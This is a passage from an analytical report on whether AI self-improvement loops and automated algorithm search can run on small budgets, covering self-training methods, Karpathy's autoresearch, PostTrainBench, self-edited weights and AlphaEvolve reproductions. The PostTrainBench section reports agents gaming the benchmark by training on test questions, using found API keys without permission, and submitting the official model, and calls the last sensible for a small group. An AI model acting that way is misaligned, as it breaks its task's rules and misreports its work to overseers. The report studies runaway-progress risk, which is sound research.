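If a loop can sustain itself only by choosing good questions and abandoning bad approaches, the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested were not capable enough to sustain one. Anthropic disputes the premise, arguing that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the sort of work Claude already does well. On this view, a few people could choose the directions while AI systems do the rest, and progress would still compound. That might be enough for runaway progress at a large company, but the loop would still need people. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

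Some evidence also suggests that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had its models propose a next step. A separate Claude model that could see how each session ended rated the AI's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Since Anthropic picked moments where the human had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is more informative, although the judge was also a Claude model.

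In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Using about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but their method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents a number to raise. Similar agents in the NeurIPS experiment had no such number and couldn't tell that their work wasn't good enough.

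### Where open-weight models stand

Open-weight models have very probably passed the starting threshold for coding agents. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved its own scaffold on two benchmarks without help from a stronger model, under both the Huxley machine's rules and the Mendel machine's. Chance could explain the six-task gain on one benchmark, but not the gain of over 40 points on Polyglot, which held up on the full benchmark. In 2023, by comparison, STOP needed GPT-4 for much simpler puzzles.

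This confidence applies mainly to code, where tests are easy to run and fairly reliable. Liu and colleagues limit their claims to coding agents.

Open-weight models are probably still below the sustaining threshold. Kirgis and colleagues did not test any, so this is an inference from closed models. If Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry a research project through, the open-weight models that trail them most likely can't either. It is much harder to say how far below the threshold they are, though the distance could be large if a sustained loop needs research judgement. If raising scores on fixed measures is enough, the main obstacle may be the compute needed to train a successor and test ideas for it, rather than the models' ability.

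## Can a loop that retrains the model run on a small budget?

A group that can't train a model from scratch can still retrain one that it has downloaded. Retraining could matter a lot because a loop that only edits a scaffold runs out of gains once the scaffold makes good use of the model. New weights can change what the model is able to do, so each round of retraining could in principle allow further gains. Unlike longer prompts or repeated attempts, new weights also don't increase the compute needed for later answers.

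Retraining takes far less compute than the original training. Suppose that in each round a model with 4 billion parameters writes a billion tokens and then learns from them. At the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token for writing and 6 for training, three rounds take

3 × (2 + 6) × 4 billion × 1 billion ≈ 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP

That is about one five-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4. Eight H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would finish in about 11 hours. For a small model, finding something new for it to learn is therefore a bigger obstacle than compute.

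### Models that write their own training problems

In 2022, a method called STaR had a model attempt problems with known answers and then train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed both the problems and the answers. Their loop works as follows:

1. The program makes two copies of a base model, a Challenger and a Solver.
2. The Challenger writes mathematics problems and the Solver attempts each one several times. Training rewards the Challenger most for problems on which the Solver succeeds about half the time.
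3. The program treats the Solver's most common answer as the correct one. It keeps a problem if between 30% and 80% of the attempts gave that answer.
4. The Solver trains on the problems that remain, and the next round starts from the updated copies.

After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks. Some of the benefit carried over to general reasoning, where Huang and colleagues measured a 3.81-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter version.

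The weak point is that the program treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose the Solver attempts a problem ten times, gets 12 four times, and gets no other answer as often. The program keeps the problem and labels it 12. If the right answer is 15, training then reinforces the mistake.

R-Zero's performance declined in later rounds, and *Questioning the Questions* (2026) attributes part of the decline to invalid problems. The researchers sampled 200 problems from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they made sense. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was 27.64% among the fifth-round problems that passed R-Zero's filter. The filter probably did harm because it selects problems that produce partial disagreement, as badly posed problems often do.

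To test whether invalid problems contributed to the decline, the researchers compared two training sets of 1,273 problems. Both contained the same 766 valid problems, but the other 507 were invalid in the original set and repaired in the second. The model trained on the repaired set finished with an average of 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.54 for the model trained on the original set. Invalid problems therefore explain some of the decline, though perhaps not all of it.

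Wrong labels are another likely cause. In *AERO* (2026), which used a model with 7 billion parameters, the accuracy of majority-vote labels had dropped to about 35% by the fifth round. The researchers say this happened partly because the problems got harder, so the drop does not mean that the model itself got worse. But labels that are wrong about two-thirds of the time are poor training data. The researchers' own labelling method also lost accuracy, although it remained much more accurate than the majority vote.

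Giving a model the correct answers does not guarantee continued progress either. *EvoCoT* (2025) gave models problems with their answers, so they had to supply only the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly in the first round and then fell to 19.3 by the third.

Other loops did better. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that a model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds, but the model labelled problems from an existing pool instead of inventing them. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a system that generates its own pictures and questions was still improving in its fifth round.

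*RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model, without human labels, to answer questions about satellite images. Test accuracy rose from 63.19% after the first round to 71.29% after the sixth, but the last round added only 0.52 points. If each gain was the same fraction of the one before, that fraction (the feedback ratio) was about 0.63, and further rounds on the same data would add less than one point in total.

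The researchers blame the fixed supply of data, because accuracy kept rising when they doubled the number of training questions at each step. Doubling may be practical for anyone with plenty of unlabelled data, but it is harder to sustain in a long-running loop, since ten doublings multiply the data by 1,024.

A more reliable remedy is a check that does not depend on the model's own assessment. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes and solves coding tasks, including working out a program's output from its input and writing a program that fits given examples. Running the code shows whether a task is valid and whether an answer is right. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that stronger checks went with stronger demonstrated self-improvement, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's own assessment at the bottom.

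### Learning how to study

R-Zero changes the model's training data but not how it is trained. With SEAL, a method from MIT, the model can influence both. Given a new passage, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples and can also specify settings such as the learning rate. The system retrains the model using the self-edit and tests the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edit that led to better scores.

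According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, two rounds of the loop raised accuracy on questions about newly learned facts from 32.7% to 47.0%. On a set of reasoning puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. Training material that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for itself worked better than material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

This is closer to recursion, because the model gets better at a step in its own improvement. It also takes a lot of compute, because judging a single self-edit means retraining the model and testing it again. Repeated edits can also erase older abilities. SEAL's developers recommend keeping ordinary facts in an external memory and changing the weights only for lessons that should permanently affect behaviour.

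### An agent that edits a training script

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent research model training with one GPU. In his announcement, which Garry's List reproduced, he explained that the person edits the instructions and the agent edits the training code, which is about 630 lines long. The agent makes a change and trains a small language model for exactly five minutes. It measures how well the new model predicts text outside the training data, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries another.

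This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. On an H100, those 100 experiments would use at most

100 × 300 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second = 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP

At $2 to $3 an hour, the GPU would cost about $17 to $25, plus whatever the agent's own model costs to run.

*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes to a related project, nanochat, in 12 hours and improved its predictions without slowing training. Nanochat can train a model comparable to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in about two hours on eight H100s. Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch* says that Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, reported a 19% better validation score on his own model after one night. This figure is self-reported, and a gain that large may mainly show that the starting code was poorly tuned.

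Autoresearch shows that a loop of experiments can be very cheap, but it isn't recursive self-improvement. The agent runs on a far more capable model than the small one it trains, and the small model is never used to do the research. The agent's model would benefit only if its developer adopted the discoveries and they still worked at a much larger scale. The five-minute runs also favour whatever learns fastest on one particular chip.

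### Agents that post-train a small model

*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents a broader task. An agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark, one H100 and ten hours. It has to find or create training data, choose a method and train the model to score higher on the benchmark. The full test pairs seven benchmarks with four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each attempt can use at most 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, roughly as much compute as a night of autoresearch.

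The best agent in the March results averaged 23.2%, while the versions that companies had post-trained and released averaged 51.1%. The companies presumably used far more compute, but they also tried to make their models good at many things, while the agents could aim at a single benchmark. This sometimes helped the agents do better. On a test of calling software functions correctly, GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma 3 4B to 89%, higher than the official version of that model.

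Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, using API keys they had found to generate data without permission, or downloading the official post-trained model and submitting it. Downloading the official model breaks the benchmark's rules, but it would be sensible for a small group that just wants a capable model, because the official version is free and usually better than anything the agents trained.

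The March scores are probably out of date. *TrainExplorer* (2026) applies the same benchmark and time limit to newer agents, including ones that run on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also compares several methods in which GLM-5.2, from a family of open-weight models, directs the training. A group could therefore attempt the whole process without a closed model.

In PostTrainBench, as in autoresearch, one model does the work and a different model improves. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system meant to connect the two. The system generates many post-training tasks and records agents working on them. Training on those records could make a model better at post-training, and that model might then post-train its successor more effectively, which is the recursive step PostTrainBench lacks.

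### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes self-rewriting, a method in which a model changes its own weights without any training. Qwen3.5 27B is given access to its weights and its marked answers to practice mathematics problems. It writes short programs that alter the weights, then compares the edited version with the original on the same problems. The software blocks the usual training tools. Before submission, the software tests the edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model then decides whether to submit or withdraw it.

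Each of the eight sessions lasted about three hours on a single GPU. In the best session, an edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gain looks real, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 8.1 points.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Huxiu wrongly described them as eight consecutive rounds of improvement. The model withdrew in five sessions. The other three went as follows.

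| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in seven layers | +2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversed and magnified, in one late layer's output, a pattern that differs between finished and unfinished answers | +6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1, by 0.5 in all 48 layers that have it | +2.5 points | 63.8% |

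Fan and colleagues say that the model in use "only gets better". Each submitted edit replaced the one before, and the scores happened to rise. If session 8 had come before session 1, the loop would have replaced its best edit with its worst. The check on reserved problems would not have prevented this, because it gave both edits the same score. The experiment is best understood as eight separate attempts, and it offers no evidence that the gains compound.

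The gain is also weak evidence of better mathematical ability. The original model often failed to finish its answers, and in one case it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the length limit. The edit from session 8 cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%. That 7.5-point drop is large enough to account for the whole 6.6-point gain. The model seems to have fixed a fault that kept it from finishing problems it could already solve.

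Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and most of its code failed to run. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion-parameter model eventually withdrew its edits, but the 9-billion-parameter model submitted one that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale.

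This is plausible, but the comparison rests on little evidence. Each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit in the session with the same limit on answer length. It succeeded when shorter practice answers let it run more tests, and its largest gains came after the researchers had improved the procedure further. The smaller models were not tested with the shorter answers or the improved procedure.

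In a separate test, Fan and colleagues replaced eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with noise, and the copy's score on unseen problems fell to 0%. The undamaged model found the matrix and raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. This partly restored a lost ability rather than adding a new one. The researchers leave it to future work to have an edited model run the next session on itself.

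### Alternating between scaffold and model

If a better model works best with a different scaffold, a loop might benefit from updating the two in turn. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes a system that tries many scaffolds with the current model, retrains the model on data from the results, and then searches for scaffolds again. Each search would improve the current agent and provide training data for the next version of the model.

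But so far they have carried out only the part before retraining. They tested 65 scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, all with a MiniMax model. The starting scaffold solved 50 tasks, the best of the 64 alternatives solved 52, and 23 alternatives solved none. With one attempt per task and that many alternatives, a lead of two tasks could easily be luck. On 55 SWE-bench tasks, the starting scaffold and the same alternative each solved 44.

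The search did produce varied results to learn from. Between them, the 65 scaffolds solved 79 of the 100 tasks, although nobody could have known in advance which scaffold to use for which task. From 200 attempts at 20 SWE-bench tasks, Fan and Huang extracted 438 training records. Some pair a correct solution with one that fixed the reported bug but broke something else. They did not train a model on these records, and they say that doing so convincingly will need more data and training methods that preserve the model's other abilities. HELIX is therefore a plan for a loop that changes both the scaffold and the model, with evidence only for changing the scaffold.

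### Has any loop produced a better model than the best available?

These loops have only brought small models closer to what larger ones already do, usually on tasks with answers a program can check. In PostTrainBench, the models that agents trained usually fell far short of even the official versions of the same small models. Qwen3.5 27B improved on its earlier score, mostly by finishing more answers, and nanochat's target is a model from 2019.

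This supports the view that a small budget cannot sustain runaway progress today. But a group with one harmful purpose doesn't need the best general model. The function-calling result shows that ten hours on one GPU can sometimes produce a model that is better at one task than a company's general-purpose version of the same model. Such a group would probably also start from a much stronger model than Gemma 3 4B.

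Starting from a stronger model costs more, largely because training it takes more memory. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights and the information used to update them. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, renting them costs roughly $10,000 to $14,000 a day. Methods that train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged need little more memory than running the model does. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 25 chips.

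A well-funded start-up could pay for either, so cost alone would not restrict this kind of retraining to frontier developers. It is harder to predict how much a stronger model would gain. Fan and colleagues used a model with 27 billion parameters, and most of the other experiments used models with 8 billion or fewer. A stronger model could write better problems and choose better edits, but its developer may already have fixed the weaknesses that made the small models easy to improve.

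## Do valuable AI-discovered optimizations need a large company's resources?

A group with little compute can also use its model, unchanged, to search for better algorithms. A faster way to multiply matrices or a better way to assign jobs to machines lets the same chips do more AI work. Google's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system for this kind of search, and one of its discoveries made training Google's own models slightly cheaper. It is therefore a good test of whether such discoveries require a large company's resources.

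### How evolutionary program search works

In evolutionary program search, a language model proposes code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores it, and the best programs go into later prompts as examples to improve on. Self-modifying agents apply much the same loop to their own code, whereas evolutionary program search improves some other program and leaves the model and most of the search procedure unchanged.

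Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced an early version, FunSearch. They tried it on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid such that no three lie on a line. Each coordinate has three possible values, so the eight-dimensional grid has 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 points. FunSearch does not choose the points directly. It evolves a short function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed program then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. Each round goes as follows:

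1. FunSearch picks two earlier functions from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the weaker one first.
2. The language model writes a third function.
3. The evaluator runs it and counts the points in the resulting set.
4. If the function works, it joins the database and may appear in later prompts.

The database keeps several separate populations so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the weaker half and restarts each with a good function from one of the remaining populations.

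In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Only four of 140 runs got that far.

### Fewer samples, heavier tests

FunSearch used Codey, a Google model chosen for speed, and needed about a million samples to get its results. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates that generating two million programs for a related problem would take 15 A100 chips and five CPU servers two days and cost $800 to $1,400. One in 35 cap set runs succeeded, so if those runs cost about the same, each success cost $28,000 to $49,000 on average.

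That estimate assumes StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. On the related problem, Codey found a complete solution in two of five runs and StarCoder in none. But StarCoder's partial solutions improved on the best published bound. A university group could therefore have made a mathematical discovery this way in 2023.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, shifts the work from generating programs to testing them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems.

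| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Testing one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips if necessary |
| Models | Small ones; larger ones did not help | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro; stronger ones help |

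In FunSearch's two-day run, 160 evaluators would handle two million programs, spending about 14 seconds of processor time on each. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs so few samples that it can feasibly spend around 100 compute-hours on each candidate. At that rate, a search with 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 compute-hours. That would cost $1 million to $1.5 million on H100s at $2 to $3 an hour, or $20,000 on ordinary processor cores at 4 cents an hour.

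Most searches should require far less than this. AlphaEvolve can test each candidate on small, easy cases first and drop the failures, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its agents. In many of the mathematical searches, each candidate ran for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds.

### What Google has gained

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room, or the reverse, and the spare capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores how well a job fits a machine. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

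AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model family it runs on. The speed of a large matrix multiplication depends on how a kernel divides it into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the blocks that made one important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues say that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering work, while Google's announcement says they replaced weeks of work.

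The system also achieved a 32% speedup in an attention kernel, code that does a central part of a language model's computation. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, although later design tools found them independently.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. This is only 2% fewer, but the new method also works recursively on blocks of larger matrices. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take five levels of recursion, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications ((48/49)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.90). This count ignores additions and the time to move data, and Google presents the result as mathematics, not as a saving in its data centres.

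Anyone can check the matrix algorithm. The infrastructure figures are Google's own measurements of its own workloads, so they are harder to confirm.

In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, Google DeepMind claims that the system is now a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut excess data writing in Spanner, a Google database, by 20%. Klarna, a payments company and outside customer, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

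In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve's effect on its own development as moderate, with feedback loops that took months. It would take about 69 savings of 1% to halve the cost of training, because 0.99<sup>69</sup> ≈ 0.5. At one a month, that would take almost six years. A doubling like Klarna's would halve the cost at once, but a gain that large suggests the original code had a lot of room for improvement.

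### Does the search need the strongest models?

Novikov and colleagues replaced AlphaEvolve's mixture of models with a single small one, and results on the matrix multiplication problems were clearly worse. Results also got worse when they removed the evolutionary part, so that every prompt started from the same initial program. The small-model experiment supports the claim that better models help, but it removed both a stronger model and the mixture at the same time.

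Mixing cheaper models with top ones may itself improve results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a larger study of 67 mathematical problems, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better when it occasionally used cheaper models than when it used only top ones. They suggest that weaker models add variety, even though their ideas are worse on average.

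They also compared a strong model with a cheap one on an autocorrelation problem, which concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The strong model cost 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so its total cost would be 7 to 15 times lower if the calls were of similar length. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the best published bound, at a cost of "a few USD" in model fees.

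This did not work on a harder problem about Nikodym sets, which are sets of points defined by conditions on lines. The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. A small budget therefore buys many attempts at problems a weak model can solve, but extra attempts may not make up for a lack of ability.

Access to a strong enough model is less of an obstacle for people outside large companies than it used to be. AlphaEvolve's first published results came from Gemini 2.0 models, and the best open-weight models of 2026 are very probably stronger.

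### What have others matched?

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but outside developers soon wrote their own versions. OpenEvolve is the version later papers most often use for comparison. *TurboEvolve* (2026) compares a more economical search with OpenEvolve, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. The table below compares their results with the records Novikov and colleagues reported. Dollar amounts include only fees for model calls.

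| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | OpenEvolve | TurboEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 2.63129 ($22.51) | 2.63585 ($1.12) |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.90251 ($16.42) | 0.91688 ($6.53) |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.51162 ($16.49) | 1.50997 ($5.39) |
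| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.36277 ($19.64) | 0.35363 ($10.31) |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.40553 ($15.50) | 0.38096 ($4.68) |

TurboEvolve matched AlphaEvolve on circle packing and beat its 2025 result on the second autocorrelation inequality. On the other three problems, it fell slightly short of the record before AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve beat AlphaEvolve on one problem and fell short of the earlier record on four. With a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, both systems beat the earlier record on the first autocorrelation inequality, for $13.97 and $2.00, but neither matched AlphaEvolve's result. An outsider can therefore get close to these records, and sometimes beat them, for a few dollars.

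Other groups have used models they can run themselves. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a single open-weight model, with default settings, was competitive with an earlier system at designing heuristics. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash in its comparison with OpenEvolve.

Unlike AlphaEvolve, some of its successors also train the model on the problem during the search. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds this training to AlphaEvolve's basic design. TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts, or 25,600 in all. The paper gives OpenEvolve the same number of attempts, but notes that OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that they left too little space for many of its answers. So the comparison is probably unfair to OpenEvolve.

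*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) reduces the requirements much further. It trains small add-ons to Qwen3-8B on one graphics card for about 32 hours, with 384 attempts per run. If the card rents for $1 to $2 an hour, a run costs about $32 to $64. The method matched TTT-Discover's best published result on circle packing. On the Erdős problem, it reached a bound of about 0.3822, which is worse than both records in the table. The paper's new technique also did slightly worse on this problem than the ordinary version.

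Matching a published record is easier than setting one, because the later group knows that a better answer exists and which kinds of search have worked. The solutions may also be in newer models' training data. But groups outside large companies have made new discoveries too. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new results from a system based on OpenEvolve. A Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of ones that a matrix of zeros and ones can contain without forming a forbidden pattern.

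The model fees also leave out expert labour. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked over many months to refine their problem statements and scoring rules. Some problems are presumably much easier to specify than others. Skilled people are scarce, but not all of them work at the largest AI companies.

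### Finding, testing and profiting

Finding an optimisation, testing it on real infrastructure and profiting from it require different resources. The reproductions show that finding one can take few resources, at least when a program can score candidates quickly.

Testing a circle packing is easy, since an ordinary computer can check whether the circles overlap. Testing Borg's new formula took far more resources. Google ran it in a simulator based on past workloads, checked it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then measured the result across its data centres. The formula is short enough for anyone to write down, but only Google could find out that it suits Google's jobs. Scale also makes a small gain easier to detect. On a cluster of 100 machines, a 0.7% gain is less than one machine's capacity, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide it.

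Weco's kernel checks showed that simple tests can also mislead, but Weco was able to run those checks without being a frontier developer. A group needs test equipment on the scale at which it plans to use an optimisation. If it wants to run a model faster on eight H100s, it can test the optimisation on those eight chips.

Profit depends much more on size:

net gain = share saved × spending − cost of searching and testing

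An optimization that cuts training costs by 1% saves $5 million on a $500 million training run and $500 on a $50,000 run. If finding and testing it costs either developer $10,000, the large one gains $4.99 million and the small one loses $9,500. The small developer would have to spend $1 million on training to break even.

Smaller developers do have some advantages. Their code may be less polished to begin with, so their savings can be larger. If doubling the training speed halves the cost, it saves $25,000 on the $50,000 run, enough to pay for the search. They can also share discoveries. If ten thousand groups each save $500, they save $5 million in total, although none would have paid for the work alone.

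They no longer need to build the search system either. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud, and Google made the service generally available in July 2026. Google can still refuse customers, but it can't withdraw OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve.

The difference in profit helps explain why many of the best-known optimisations come from Google. Google has more reason than anyone else to look for a 1% saving, so its record is poor evidence that others could not find one. AlphaEvolve and its successors do little to show that finding consequential optimisations takes frontier resources. They better support the narrower claim that improvements to a huge computing system are hard to test and worth little without such a system.

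The evidence is weakest for new training methods. Most of the results from outside large companies concern mathematical problems whose solutions can be scored quickly and exactly. Scoring a new training method requires training a model with it, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one.

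## Must new training methods be tested at frontier scale?

Testing every new training method in a full-sized run would be too expensive, so researchers try ideas on small models first. If the results often don't hold for larger models, only developers with a lot of compute for experiments can tell which ideas are worth using.

### How a method can fail a small test and win a large one

Researchers often compare training methods by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new one needs. If the old method takes 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and the new one takes half that, the gain is 2x. A gain below 1 means the new method needs more compute than the old one.

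The gain may change with the size of the run. A scale-dependent innovation is a training method whose benefit grows with the compute used, so that it looks small in small tests. This can happen because loss tends to fall along a power law:

loss = floor + *A* × *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>

Here *C* is the training compute, and the floor is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. *A* and *α* depend on the method, and a larger *α* means the loss falls faster as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an *α* of 0.067 for the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, and 0.093 for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

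Suppose an old and a new method have these two exponents and do equally well at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, about an hour's work for one H100. If *C* is the compute used with the new method, then

gain = (*C* / 10<sup>18</sup>)<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup> ≈ (*C* / 10<sup>18</sup>)<sup>0.39</sup>

| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.17x |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 1x |
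| 10<sup>20</sup> | 6x |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 36x |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | about 1,300x |

A researcher who tried the new method only at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP would find it needs six times as much compute as the old one and would probably drop it.

The crossing point in this example is invented, but something similar happened with the rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and others recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022, the developers of a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. A formula from Gundlach and colleagues puts the gain from switching to the 2022 rule at about 1.2x for a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 18x at 10<sup>24</sup>. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because it was extrapolated from small models.

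### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers have used to develop new methods. It catalogues 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers described their training in detail.

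For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware. Training the models in the original Transformer paper took a total of 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, on one machine with eight chips of a type Nvidia released in 2016. One H100 at full speed could do that much computation in 11 hours.

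Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their developers did not have to train a whole model to check the result. But some need many chips at once. One method for splitting a model across chips, for example, used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. They could have developed about half with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about ten days. A separate limit on hardware, equivalent to eight H100s, would also have allowed about half. Going by his table, roughly a third of the innovations clearly meet both limits.

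These results are evidence against the claim that useful training research takes frontier-scale compute. The entry that used the most compute, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the estimated compute for training Grok 4.

There are several reasons to think that the catalogue understates the compute involved:

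- It covers published successes. Researchers also spend compute on failed ideas and on early trials that never reach a paper.
- It covers the paper that introduced each idea. Confirming that an idea still works in a much larger model can take far more compute, often in later work by other people.
- It leaves out methods that companies keep secret, and the companies with the most secrets also have the most compute.

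Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the FLOP per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. Of the eight innovations from 2024, seven took at least 6.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and none would fit under the GPT-2 cap. The median was about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 30% of peak speed and $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs $220,000 to $330,000, which is affordable for a start-up but not for a hobbyist. If the trend continues, Barnett expects a median of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2028.

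But the growing use of compute does not prove that researchers need more of it. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, and Barnett expects that under a cap on compute they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

### Do the important methods need more compute?

Barnett counts the Transformer and a minor change to the training data equally. Even if half of the methods in the catalogue need little compute, most of the progress could still require a lot of it if the few methods that matter most are the ones that need scale.

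Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, makes this argument in a guest post for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted well-known methods into those that help at every scale and those that pay off mainly in large models. They then added some of the methods to small versions of GPT-2. The accompanying paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), gives these compute-equivalent gains:

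| Method | Expected to need scale? | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52x | 0.96x |
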